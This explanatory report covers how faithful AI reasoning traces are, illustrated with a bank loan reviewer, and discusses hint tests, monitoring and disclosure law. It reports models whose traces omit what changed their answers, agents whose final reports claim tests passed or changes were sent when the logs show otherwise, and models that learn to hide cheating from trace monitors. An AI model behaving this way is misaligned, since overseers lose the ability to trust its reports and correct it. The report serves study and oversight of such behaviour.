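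The reasoning on her screen is plausible and correct but not faithful. Reasoning is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, *correct* if its facts are true and its conclusion follows from them, and *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output. Other combinations are possible too:

| Case | Plausible | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man with the repaid car loan, refused because the system relied on old register data | Yes | No | Yes |
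| The woman with a true ratio of 40%, refused because of her postcode | Yes | Yes | No |
| An applicant refused after a page of garbled notes in which the system worked out the right ratio | No | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the steps with the file can expose the repaid loan but not the postcode's influence, because nothing in the woman's file contradicts the steps. To detect that influence, someone has to change something and rerun the system. Researchers either add something to the question and see whether the steps mention it, or alter the steps and see whether the answer changes.

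### Planting a hint

The hint test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added a bias to the prompt, such as an expert's supposed opinion, which changed models' answers while the traces gave other reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) later tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, both since replaced by newer models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

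Young ran the test on 12 models whose files anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1 and several newer ones. The test works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Have another language model read the trace and judge whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

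Young used 498 questions, and 10,276 cases remained for the five kinds of text hint. The traces included an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference between models.

Traces acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged 79% of hints from a supposedly stolen answer key, 54% of those from a professor, and 36% of those claiming that the model had given the same answer before. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If postcodes help predict defaults, they may be more like a helpful hint than a stolen answer key, so a good overall score would be little evidence that traces acknowledge the use of postcodes.

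The rate also depends on how the traces are judged. Young recounted the same cases by searching for keywords and sending only the unclear traces to a panel of three models. The overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 54% to 97%. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the first count was based on whether the answer depended on the hint. A trace could therefore pass the keyword search but fail the first test if it mentions the professor, includes a plan to solve the problem independently, and then ends on the professor's answer. The ranking of models also changes, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh of the twelve by the first count and first by the second.

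A failed hint test is meant to show that the trace leaves out something that changed the answer. It can be a false alarm, because a model may change its answer by chance when asked again. When the hint was about a previous answer, only 650 of 5,976 answers changed to the hinted option. Suppose 2% of all answers would have done so without the hint. Then about 120 of the 650 had nothing to do with the hint, and there was no reason for their traces to mention it. Excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate from 36% to 44%. Any weak hint has this problem. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a stricter test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, kept only problems that the model failed ten times out of ten without help, and asked for a number instead of a choice between options.

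*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that a hint can change the answer through the trace even when the trace never mentions it, so an unmentioned hint doesn't prove that the displayed steps played no part in the decision. Suppose the woman's postcode made the system treat her annual bonus as too irregular to count. Leaving out the bonus pushed her ratio over the ceiling, and the ratio led to the refusal. The steps on the screen did produce the decision, but they don't show that the system ignored her bonus because of her postcode.

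This won't reassure the reviewer much. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that hidden information can nudge such choices while the text still sounds plausible, so she may find no logical holes. She would have to compare how the system treats bonuses for applicants from other postcodes with this one.

Passing the test is limited evidence too, because a trace that mentions the professor might still omit the postcode. Models may also ignore the planted hints, which leaves few cases to judge. Without special prompting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of METR's clues more than 85% of the time.

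All these figures concern the trace, which some suppliers withhold, showing only the final answer with a short explanation. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though answers to multiple-choice questions may leave out the hint simply because they are short. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

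### Shortening or corrupting the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the question the same and changed the reasoning trace. They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer at each point. If the answer no longer changed after the first sentence, the remaining sentences probably did not produce it.

They also inserted mistakes. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. It arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the text was clearly affecting the answer.

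The results varied widely by task. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are roughly the average chance that the tampering changes the answer.

| Task | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

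Two further tests checked for hidden uses of the text. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the trace's benefit did not come just from extra computing time. Rewording the trace hardly changed accuracy, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording.

These figures are out of date, because the model dates from 2023 or earlier and its traces averaged four sentences, whereas current models can write pages. More recent tests use the same idea. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes making up to five corrupted versions of each trace, each damaged at a different point, and deleting everything after the damaged step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises a similar measurement, in which corrupted steps stopped affecting the answer 70–85% of the way through the trace. If that holds generally,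 the last part of a long trace may have little effect on the answer. The same summary mentions a finding that training models only on whether their answers are correct lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

If editing the displayed steps changes the answer, the system must have been using them, but they may still be incomplete. For example, if the postcode led the system to ignore the woman's bonus, the steps might leave out both. Adding the bonus back would change the decision, so the steps would pass the test even though they still don't mention the postcode.

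If the answer stays the same after the displayed steps are deleted or altered, the model may not have needed them. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still write out a correct explanation, and deleting it won't change their answer. A model that notices a planted mistake and corrects it will also give the same answer, even though it used the steps. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the fact can be faithful, and that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers. False alarms are therefore most likely on easy tasks, such as dividing €960 by €2,400.

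### The dispute over what the text means

Researchers often assume that a trace explains the answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces and estimated that 244 treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption is wrong and dangerous. Developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, whatever text comes before them. This favours text that helps the model reach those answers, even if it makes no sense to a reader. The text resembles human reasoning because the model learned from human writing, so the word "aha" in a trace isn't evidence that the model had a sudden insight. The researchers accept that some passages may describe real reasoning, but they think this could be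 accidental and that users can't count on it.

Their evidence includes small models that they trained to find routes through mazes. A program could check whether each trace was a valid search, and a trace's validity was only loosely related to whether the route was correct. Models trained on traces from the wrong mazes did as well as models trained on traces from the right ones, or better.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which Kambhampati co-wrote, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. Some models learned from correct traces, some from traces belonging to other problems, and some from traces in which the researchers had scrambled the words and numbers in the opening sentences.

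| What the model learned from | Correct at 15 operations | Correct at 20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Traces with the first 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| Traces with the first 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Traces from other problems | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| No traces | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Always answering "zero" would score about 15%. Across all problems of up to 15 operations, models that wrote traces for the wrong problem got 82% right, and models that wrote no trace got 88%. These scores don't prove that the content of the trace is irrelevant, because most of the problems were short enough to solve without writing anything. On the longer ones, only relevant text helped, and it helped a lot.

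The scrambled traces support Kambhampati's view. None of them passed the checks, and the scrambled part was unreadable, yet the model did much better with them than with no trace. So text can carry useful computation without meaning anything to a reader, although in this case most of the text after the scrambled part was still readable.

Models trained on correct traces did not always produce correct ones. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 0.5% at 15. About half of these invalid traces looked fine on their own and failed only when a program compared them with the problem. For example, a step might use a wrong quantity that happens to have the same value as the right one. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying these figures, which come from small models, to leading models. A loan reviewer could still benefit from checking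 where each number came from as well as the arithmetic, especially when an application is unusual.

METR replies to the sceptics that models have to write down some of their reasoning when it is difficult. It tested large models from 2025 on maths problems they could not solve unaided, and gave them a clue to each answer. Some clues were themselves puzzles. In one, an email exchange, the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the model could not use without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

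METR calls this standard *relaxed faithfulness*. Under a strict standard, which requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. The traces were still informative, because OpenAI's o3 could read them without seeing the clues and flag 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used one. It also flagged 3.8% of the runs without a clue. If only one run in a hundred involved a clue, about four in five flags would be false. METR had also prompted the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

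There is a theoretical reason to expect METR's result. A language model processes each word through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in a row before it writes something down. To do a longer calculation, it has to write an intermediate result and read it back. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a measure of this limit, the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that a version of this measure has grown slowly in open-weight models in recent years. They warn that some design changes could make traces much less useful for monitoring.

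The two sides are partly answering different questions. The argument about depth shows that long computations must pass through the text, but not that a person can understand them by reading it. METR's results suggest that people could mostly understand the text of large models in 2025, at least for this kind of task. Kambhampati and colleagues expect the text to become harder to understand as developers train models more heavily on final answers alone. In September 2026, OpenAI found that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

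The reassuring results apply least to the case the loan reviewer most needs to catch, a refusal based on a postcode. That decision takes no long calculation, so the system can make it without writing the reason in the trace. METR's models also could not have solved their problems honestly, which made it easier to catch them, whereas the loan system can calculate a debt ratio correctly and still decide on the postcode. A trace is more likely to reveal an agent working out a complicated way around the bank's rules.

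### Comparing an agent's report with its action log

An agent's actions are easier to check than its reasoning because the action log records them. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude actions from their criticism because an action affects things outside the model, whatever the surrounding text means.

The agent's final report is also just text that the agent wrote. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims about what the agent did. A language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Reports were only slightly less complete when the developer later had to change the agent's code, so an incomplete report is a weak sign that the code will need changes.

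The log supported some of the claims but not others:

| Claim in the report | What the log contained |
|---|---|
| All tests passed | Searches through the test files, but no test run |
| The agent had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code | Edits and a status check, but nothing sent |
| The agent had posted a review comment | A command that posted the comment |

How the reviewer should check a claim depends on its type. About 63% of the claims in the reports were about actions, and for these she should find the log entry where the agent took the action. She has to read the command itself, because searching a test file and running it can both appear as "command executed". Another 32% were about outcomes, such as a fixed bug, and for these she needs the entry that shows the outcome was checked. If the loan agent reports that an employer confirmed a salary, the log should contain the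 employer's reply as well as the agent's email. The remaining 5% were claims that the agent had not done something, so she should search the log for anything that contradicts them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also put a number on how far a report drifts back towards an abandoned plan. They first measure how far the log departs from the plan:

divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order ÷ all planned steps).

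Suppose the loan agent plans to read the payslip, query the register, email the employer and draft a letter, but never sends the email. Three of the four planned steps appear in the log in order, so the divergence is 0.25. If the report lists all four steps, it matches the plan completely but the log only three-quarters. The difference, 0.25, is the *repair index*. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

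Divergence averaged 0.36 in the real sessions, and the repair index tended to rise with it (correlation 0.55). The study sorted actions into only six broad types, so the index shows a pattern across many sessions but can't identify a particular false sentence.

If the bank has another language model compare the report with the log, that model may miss many unsupported claims. In the study, a person checked 99 claims and found no support in the log for 63 of them, but the language model accepted 37 of those 63. It rejected only 7 claims that the person had found support for, so its errors mostly favoured the agent.

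### The order of checks

With two minutes per case, the reviewer should start with checks that work even if the trace is unfaithful.

1. Check the decision against the file. Look up the facts that could reverse it, and make sure that each step uses the right figure from a current source.
2. If an agent did the work, match its most important claims to the action log. Then search the log for messages, payments and deletions that the report leaves out.
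3. Read the trace, if it is available, for reasons that should play no part. If it mentions the postcode, hold the refusal and report the problem. If it doesn't, the postcode may still have mattered.
4. If the decision still looks odd, run the case again with the suspicious detail changed, and a few times with nothing changed to see how much the answer varies by chance.

The fourth check requires a way to rerun cases without sending any letters. It will often take more than two minutes, so it is better suited to the bank's Friday review, where someone can test many files together. Suppose the bank reruns 200 applications with a different postcode and 12 decisions change, but only 2 change when it reruns them unaltered. The postcode is then probably affecting decisions, because chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The bank also has to change the address on the payslips and letters,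 or the system could still work out where the applicant lives.

The reviewer usually can't shorten or corrupt a trace herself, so the bank should ask its supplier for the results of such tests on lending cases, and for new results whenever the model changes. Young found acknowledgement rates of 75% and 90% for two DeepSeek models, so results for one version may not hold for the next.

Swapping postcodes doesn't require anyone to trust the trace. If the swaps change decisions, the bank has to fix the system, even when every trace mentions the postcode.

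## Deciding how much of the reasoning to disclose and to whom

The postcode test requires hundreds of other people's applications and a copy of the system. The bank would not give these to the woman it refused, and its reviewer has no time to use them. The man with the repaid car loan would only need to see which debts the bank counted to find the mistake in seconds.

### What each party needs in order to act

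The reviewer can change one decision before it takes effect, so she needs the facts that could reverse it, the source and age of each fact, the action log, and the bank's internal rules, including exceptions it doesn't disclose to customers.

The applicant can correct facts about himself, contest the refusal, or change his finances and apply again. To do any of this, he needs the data the bank used, the main reason for the refusal, and some idea of what would have changed the result. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) points out in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

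An auditor or regulator can make the bank or its supplier fix the system, but the five steps behind one applicant's decision are almost useless for this. The auditor or regulator needs many decisions, a way to rerun them, and the supplier's test results.

To decide whether to choose another bank or press for a change in the law, the public needs error rates and audit findings but does not need individual people's files. It also needs someone independent to check the figures. Brundage et al. (2026), writing about audits of leading AI developers, say that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

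### The case for withholding, and what it costs

A supplier may have spent years learning which combinations of facts predict default. If it had to publish the model, a competitor could copy it for free, and fewer companies would pay to develop better ones. Applicants would lose too, because better predictions mean fewer wrongful refusals. But if the model stays secret, only the supplier can find mistakes in how it weighs those facts, and the supplier has little reason to look for mistakes that don't lose it customers.

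Disclosure is harder to decide when it involves other people's personal data. The woman can't discover the postcode's influence from her own file. The best evidence that the system treated her unfairly would be the files of people with similar finances who live across the river. But they never agreed to show her their debts, and in a small town she might recognise them even without their names.

The worry that applicants will game the criteria is strongest when a criterion is only a sign of reliability. Suppose people who apply at three in the morning default more often. If the bank published this, they would apply at noon instead and the criterion would stop working. A debt ratio is different, because someone who gets below the 35% ceiling by paying off a loan can afford to borrow more. He could also get below it by borrowing privately from a cousin and not reporting the debt, but checking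 his debts would address that better than hiding the ceiling. If the bank hides the time-of-day criterion, a nurse who applies at three because she works nights would be marked down under a rule she doesn't know about and so can't object to.

AI developers also fear that competitors will copy their model by training on its reasoning traces. This fear is reasonable, since Puduppully and colleagues' small models gained from correct traces, though only on a toy task. But copying takes a large number of traces, whereas a reviewer needs one per case. A developer could supply traces to a bank under a contract that forbids training on them. If it withholds them from everyone, reviewers can't see the guesses and assumptions that appear nowhere else.

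Finally, a trace can help people misuse the system. It might include the details that give away a forged payslip, and a forger who read it could correct them. Withholding those details protects the bank but hurts an applicant whose genuine payslip looks odd because his employer is abroad, since he never learns why it was flagged.

The need to keep information from forgers, competitors and curious neighbours is a good reason to limit what applicants and the public see. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the steps from a reviewer, who already handles confidential files, or from an auditor with a duty of secrecy.

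### Why AI companies show summaries

*What Is Reasoning*, a developer's blog post, observes that traces usually stay hidden, except in models whose files anyone can download.

 

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains why the company hid the reasoning traces of o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI wanted to monitor the traces for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. It argued that this would work only if the model was free to write its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the traces to follow its policies or please users. It also didn't want users to see traces that hadn't been trained in this way. After weighing "user experience, competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring, it chose to show users a summary written by a model. OpenAI acknowledged that this had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model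 to repeat useful ideas in its answer.

The monitoring argument supports leaving the trace alone during training, but that doesn't by itself require hiding it. If customers saw alarming passages and complained, the company would be tempted to train those passages away. That is a fair reason not to show traces to millions of people, but a weaker one for refusing a bank that wants to check loan decisions. Hiding the trace to keep a competitive advantage protects the company whether or not it makes anyone safer. Customers also pay for the hidden text, which Willison complained about in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

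Suppose the loan system's trace includes the sentence "The register is a month old, so I'll assume the car loan is still open." The summary might read "Compared his debts with the credit register." That is accurate, but it omits the guess, and a reviewer who sees only the summary wouldn't know to ask about it.

According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But a full trace can also mislead. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked another's action logs for violations. The checking model missed 19% of the logs that contained a violation when it saw only the logs, and 51% when it also received the full trace. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number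 of logs or explain the change, and a person might react differently from a model. Still, the result is a reason to check the log before opening the trace.

### Rewarding reasoning for how it looks

Developers train reasoning models by having a *grader*, usually another program, score their attempts. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model earns an average of 0.6 points when it works honestly and 1 point when it cheats undetected. The developer notices that some reasoning traces mention cheating and has the grader deduct 0.5 points for each one.

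| What the model does | Points for the task | Deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and mentions it in the trace | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Silent cheating scores highest, and a larger deduction wouldn't change that, because it affects only the middle row. OpenAI warns from its own work on monitoring that, under strong supervision of the trace, models can learn to hide their intent and continue to misbehave. If the bank's supplier penalised every trace that mentioned a postcode, the system might learn to use the postcode without mentioning it. A reviewer searching the trace for forbidden reasons would then find none.

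OpenAI published training guidelines in September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They recommend hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Graders can still penalise cheating that shows up in what the model does. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not later use of the model.

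Developers can break such a rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward calculation for Claude Mythos. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. A customer can't tell from the 8% figure how much less informative the traces became.

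Hiding the trace from graders may not be enough either. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can reason without writing anything down and control what they do write. Some changes in design and training increased one ability or the other. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but expects traces to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had called such monitoring potentially fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

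Some kinds of reward may help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a trace for how much information it carries about the model's own output, with no grader judging whether it looks acceptable. In tests on three models whose traces had become less useful for monitoring, this reward improved monitoring in all three. It might not expose the postcode, though, because a trace that reads "ratio above the ceiling, refuse" already predicts the refusal perfectly.

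### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

An Austrian woman, whom the court calls CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The phone company refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it sent her indicated that her credit was very good.

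The agency claimed that trade secrecy exempted it from saying more. An Austrian court disagreed in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce that decision. A second court then appointed an expert, who wanted CK to receive the formula, the value the agency gave each of her characteristics, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the result. The second court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

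In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person facing a solely automated decision can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company must give a concise, intelligible explanation even if its system is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't tell from either why the company refused them.

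The words "actually applied" matter when an AI system writes its own justifications. Five plausible steps about debt would not meet this standard if the postcode caused the refusal. But the woman might never find out, because a false explanation that fits the outcome gives an applicant nothing to challenge. CK, by contrast, had grounds for suspicion because the agency's account contradicted the refusal.

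The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have altered the result. For the man with the car loan, the bank could say that it would have approved him if his monthly payments had been €120 lower. He would think of the €240 loan he had repaid. He could also work out the bank's ceiling, because (960 − 120) ÷ 2,400 is 35%. The bank can't give an explanation this useful without revealing a simple threshold, but the same kind of explanation would reveal much less about a model with hundreds of variables.

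Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides what to disclose. The authority or court can order full or partial disclosure, or find another way to inform the person, but the person should still receive some information. An Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

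This lets someone test a secrecy claim without publishing the secret. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, and the GDPR entitles the authority to all the information it needs for its work. But the ruling doesn't set out how much weight to give a trade secret, so similar claims could end differently in different countries. The process is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the ruling, after which her case went back to Vienna.

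### Article 86 of the AI Act

The ruling concerns decisions that are solely automated, so the bank could argue that it does not owe this explanation if its reviewer genuinely decides each case. Article 86 of the AI Act closes much of this gap because it applies whether or not a person was involved. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, including credit scoring.

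The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lets a person ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of a decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. For the loan applicant, this would mean learning that the system recommended refusal, that an employee approved it, and that his debt ratio was the main reason. The article gives him no right to the reasoning trace. EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation, which applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

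An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. That is probably true for fully automated refusals, but the argument is less convincing for a bank with a human in the loop, where the GDPR right may not apply.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which reproduces the Act's original text, gives 2 August 2026. The postponement described earlier covers three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in another chapter. However, one of the postponed sections contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so an applicant might not be able to rely on Article 86 until those rules apply.

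### Tiered access in the loan case

The bank can settle much of the conflict by giving each party a different view.

| Who | What they see | What the bank withholds | Error that only they are likely to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | His recorded income and debts, their dates, the main reason, and what would have reversed the refusal | Other customers' data, fraud checks and the supplier's model | A repaid loan that no document mentions |
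| Reviewer | All of that, plus his file, the lending policy, the action log and, if available, the trace | Other customers' files and the supplier's model | An internal exception that the system overlooked |
| Auditor | Thousands of decisions without names, a copy of the system to rerun, sample traces and test results | Applicants' identities | The influence of postcodes |

Suppose the lender had never sent a letter about the car loan. The register would still list the debt, and nothing in the file would contradict it. The reviewer could check every source and the auditor could rerun the case repeatedly without finding the error, because only the applicant would know that he had repaid the loan. Before deciding, the bank could send him the list of debts and ask whether it is correct. This would reveal nothing about anyone else and none of the bank's secrets.

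The reviewer is better placed to catch a mistake about the bank's own rules. For example, the policy might allow a ratio of 40% for applicants with a year's payments in savings, but the system read last year's version. The applicant has never heard of the exception. An auditor who samples 200 of 10,000 files has a 2% chance of picking his, and would probably do so long after the refusal.

The woman who was refused because of her postcode has to rely on the auditor, because neither she nor the reviewer can see how the system treats similar people elsewhere. How well the auditor can protect her depends on how much access they have.

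AI companies' early arrangements with outside evaluators show what can go wrong with this kind of disclosure. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system in July and August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to some staff, and to internal code and documents on devices that never left the building. They found a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

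A later agreement, from November 2026, is better in one respect. OpenAI may ask the evaluator Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes it but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

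Limits on an auditor's tools can matter as much as limits on what it can see. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The bank's auditor should therefore be free to choose its own methods and to tell the public what it could not examine.

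Showing people different parts of the reasoning also creates errors that nobody can find alone. Suppose a fraud check flags payslips with an unfamiliar layout, and the applicant's employer changed its payroll software last month. The auditor knows about the check but not about the new software, which the applicant could explain if he knew the layout mattered. The bank could tell him that it was unable to confirm his income and ask for other proof. He could then send a bank statement, and a forger would learn very little from the same request.

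## Measuring whether trust is appropriate

The reviewer may now see the right information about each case, but the bank still doesn't know whether she uses it well. It could ask her how much she trusts the system, or count how often she agrees with it or overrides it. Each of these measures can look good even when she is approving refusals that are wrong.

### What surveys, agreement and overrides leave out

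People who say they rely on an AI system tend to follow its advice more often, but the relationship is loose. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire answers accounted for 18% of the variation in how often participants followed an AI system's advice (a correlation of 0.425). That measure includes following wrong advice. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less, so a bank that wants high survey scores might mistake its most careful reviewers for stubborn ones.

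*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a different problem with measuring agreement. Someone who accepts correct advice may have recognised that it was correct, or may have reached the same answer independently. An agreement rate counts both cases.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about overseeing AI-written software, recommends comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If the machine makes mistakes and the reviewer never overrides it, they aren't reviewing its work. But matching rates are only weak evidence of careful review, because a reviewer who overrides at random could have the same rate.

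Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out how overrides affect accuracy in yes-or-no decisions. With everything expressed as a share of all decisions,

final accuracy = system accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides.

Final accuracy is a poor guide to how people rely on a system. Suppose a system is right in 70 of 100 cases. One reviewer overrides 10 recommendations, all of them wrong. Another overrides 30, 20 wrong and 10 right. Both reach 80 correct decisions, but the first needs help finding more errors and the second needs to stop rejecting good advice.

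Accuracy can even rise when nobody's judgement has improved. A person who overrides half of this system's recommendations at random will be right 50% of the time. If a new explanation leads him to override only one in ten, still at random, he will be right 66% of the time. The bank might credit the explanation with helping him spot mistakes, when it only made him override the system less often.

### Recording a first decision

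To find out what the advice changed, Schemmer and colleagues have people decide once before they see it and again afterwards. They leave out the cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the system. Two shares remain. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) measures how often people accept a correction they need:

RAIR = cases where a wrong first decision changed to match correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first decision and correct advice.

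*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) measures how often they resist being misled:

RSR = cases where a right first decision survived wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first decision and wrong advice.

Suppose the loan reviewer does this for 100 applications, and the system is right about 80 of them.

| Her first decision | System right (80 cases) | System wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 60, and she kept them all | 5, and she kept them all |
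| Disagreed with the system | 20, and she switched in 8 | 15, and she held firm in 12 |

Her RAIR is 8/20, or 40%, and her RSR is 12/15, or 80%. She resists bad advice well but ignores most of the good advice she needs. Her final decisions match the system's in 76 cases, although it changed her mind in only 11. She was right 75 times before seeing the advice and 80 times after, so the system helped her, but the bank would have done equally well with the system alone.

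This pattern seems to be common. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and fake video detection. People adopted correct advice that contradicted their own answer 34% of the time, and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time.

Studies need to report both shares because a change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

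Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study people who see the advice straight away. They point out that in many real decisions people don't decide on their own first, and that people who do may stick to their first answer. The loan reviewer sees "refuse" before she opens the file, so her RSR in a two-step test could be higher than her resistance to wrong advice at work. The same risk applies to 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, which used the two-step method.

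### Acceptance rates and base rates

The bank can measure acceptance without a first decision, as long as it later learns which outputs were wrong. Let *H* be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts, and *F* the share of wrong outputs that she accepts. If *e* is the share of all outputs that are wrong, then

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = e × F ÷ (e × F + (1 − e) × H).

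In the table above, *F* is 8/20, or 40%, but in only 3 of those 8 cases did she abandon a right answer because of the system's advice. In the other 5, she made the same mistake on her own. *F* is the better measure of how well she protects applicants, while RSR is better for measuring whether the advice misleads her.

Suppose another reviewer accepts 75% of correct outputs and 54% of wrong ones (the rates come from an experiment covered in the next section). If the system is right half the time, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

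0.5 × 0.54 ÷ (0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 41.9%.

If the system is right 95% of the time, it is

0.05 × 0.54 ÷ (0.05 × 0.54 + 0.95 × 0.75) = 3.7%.

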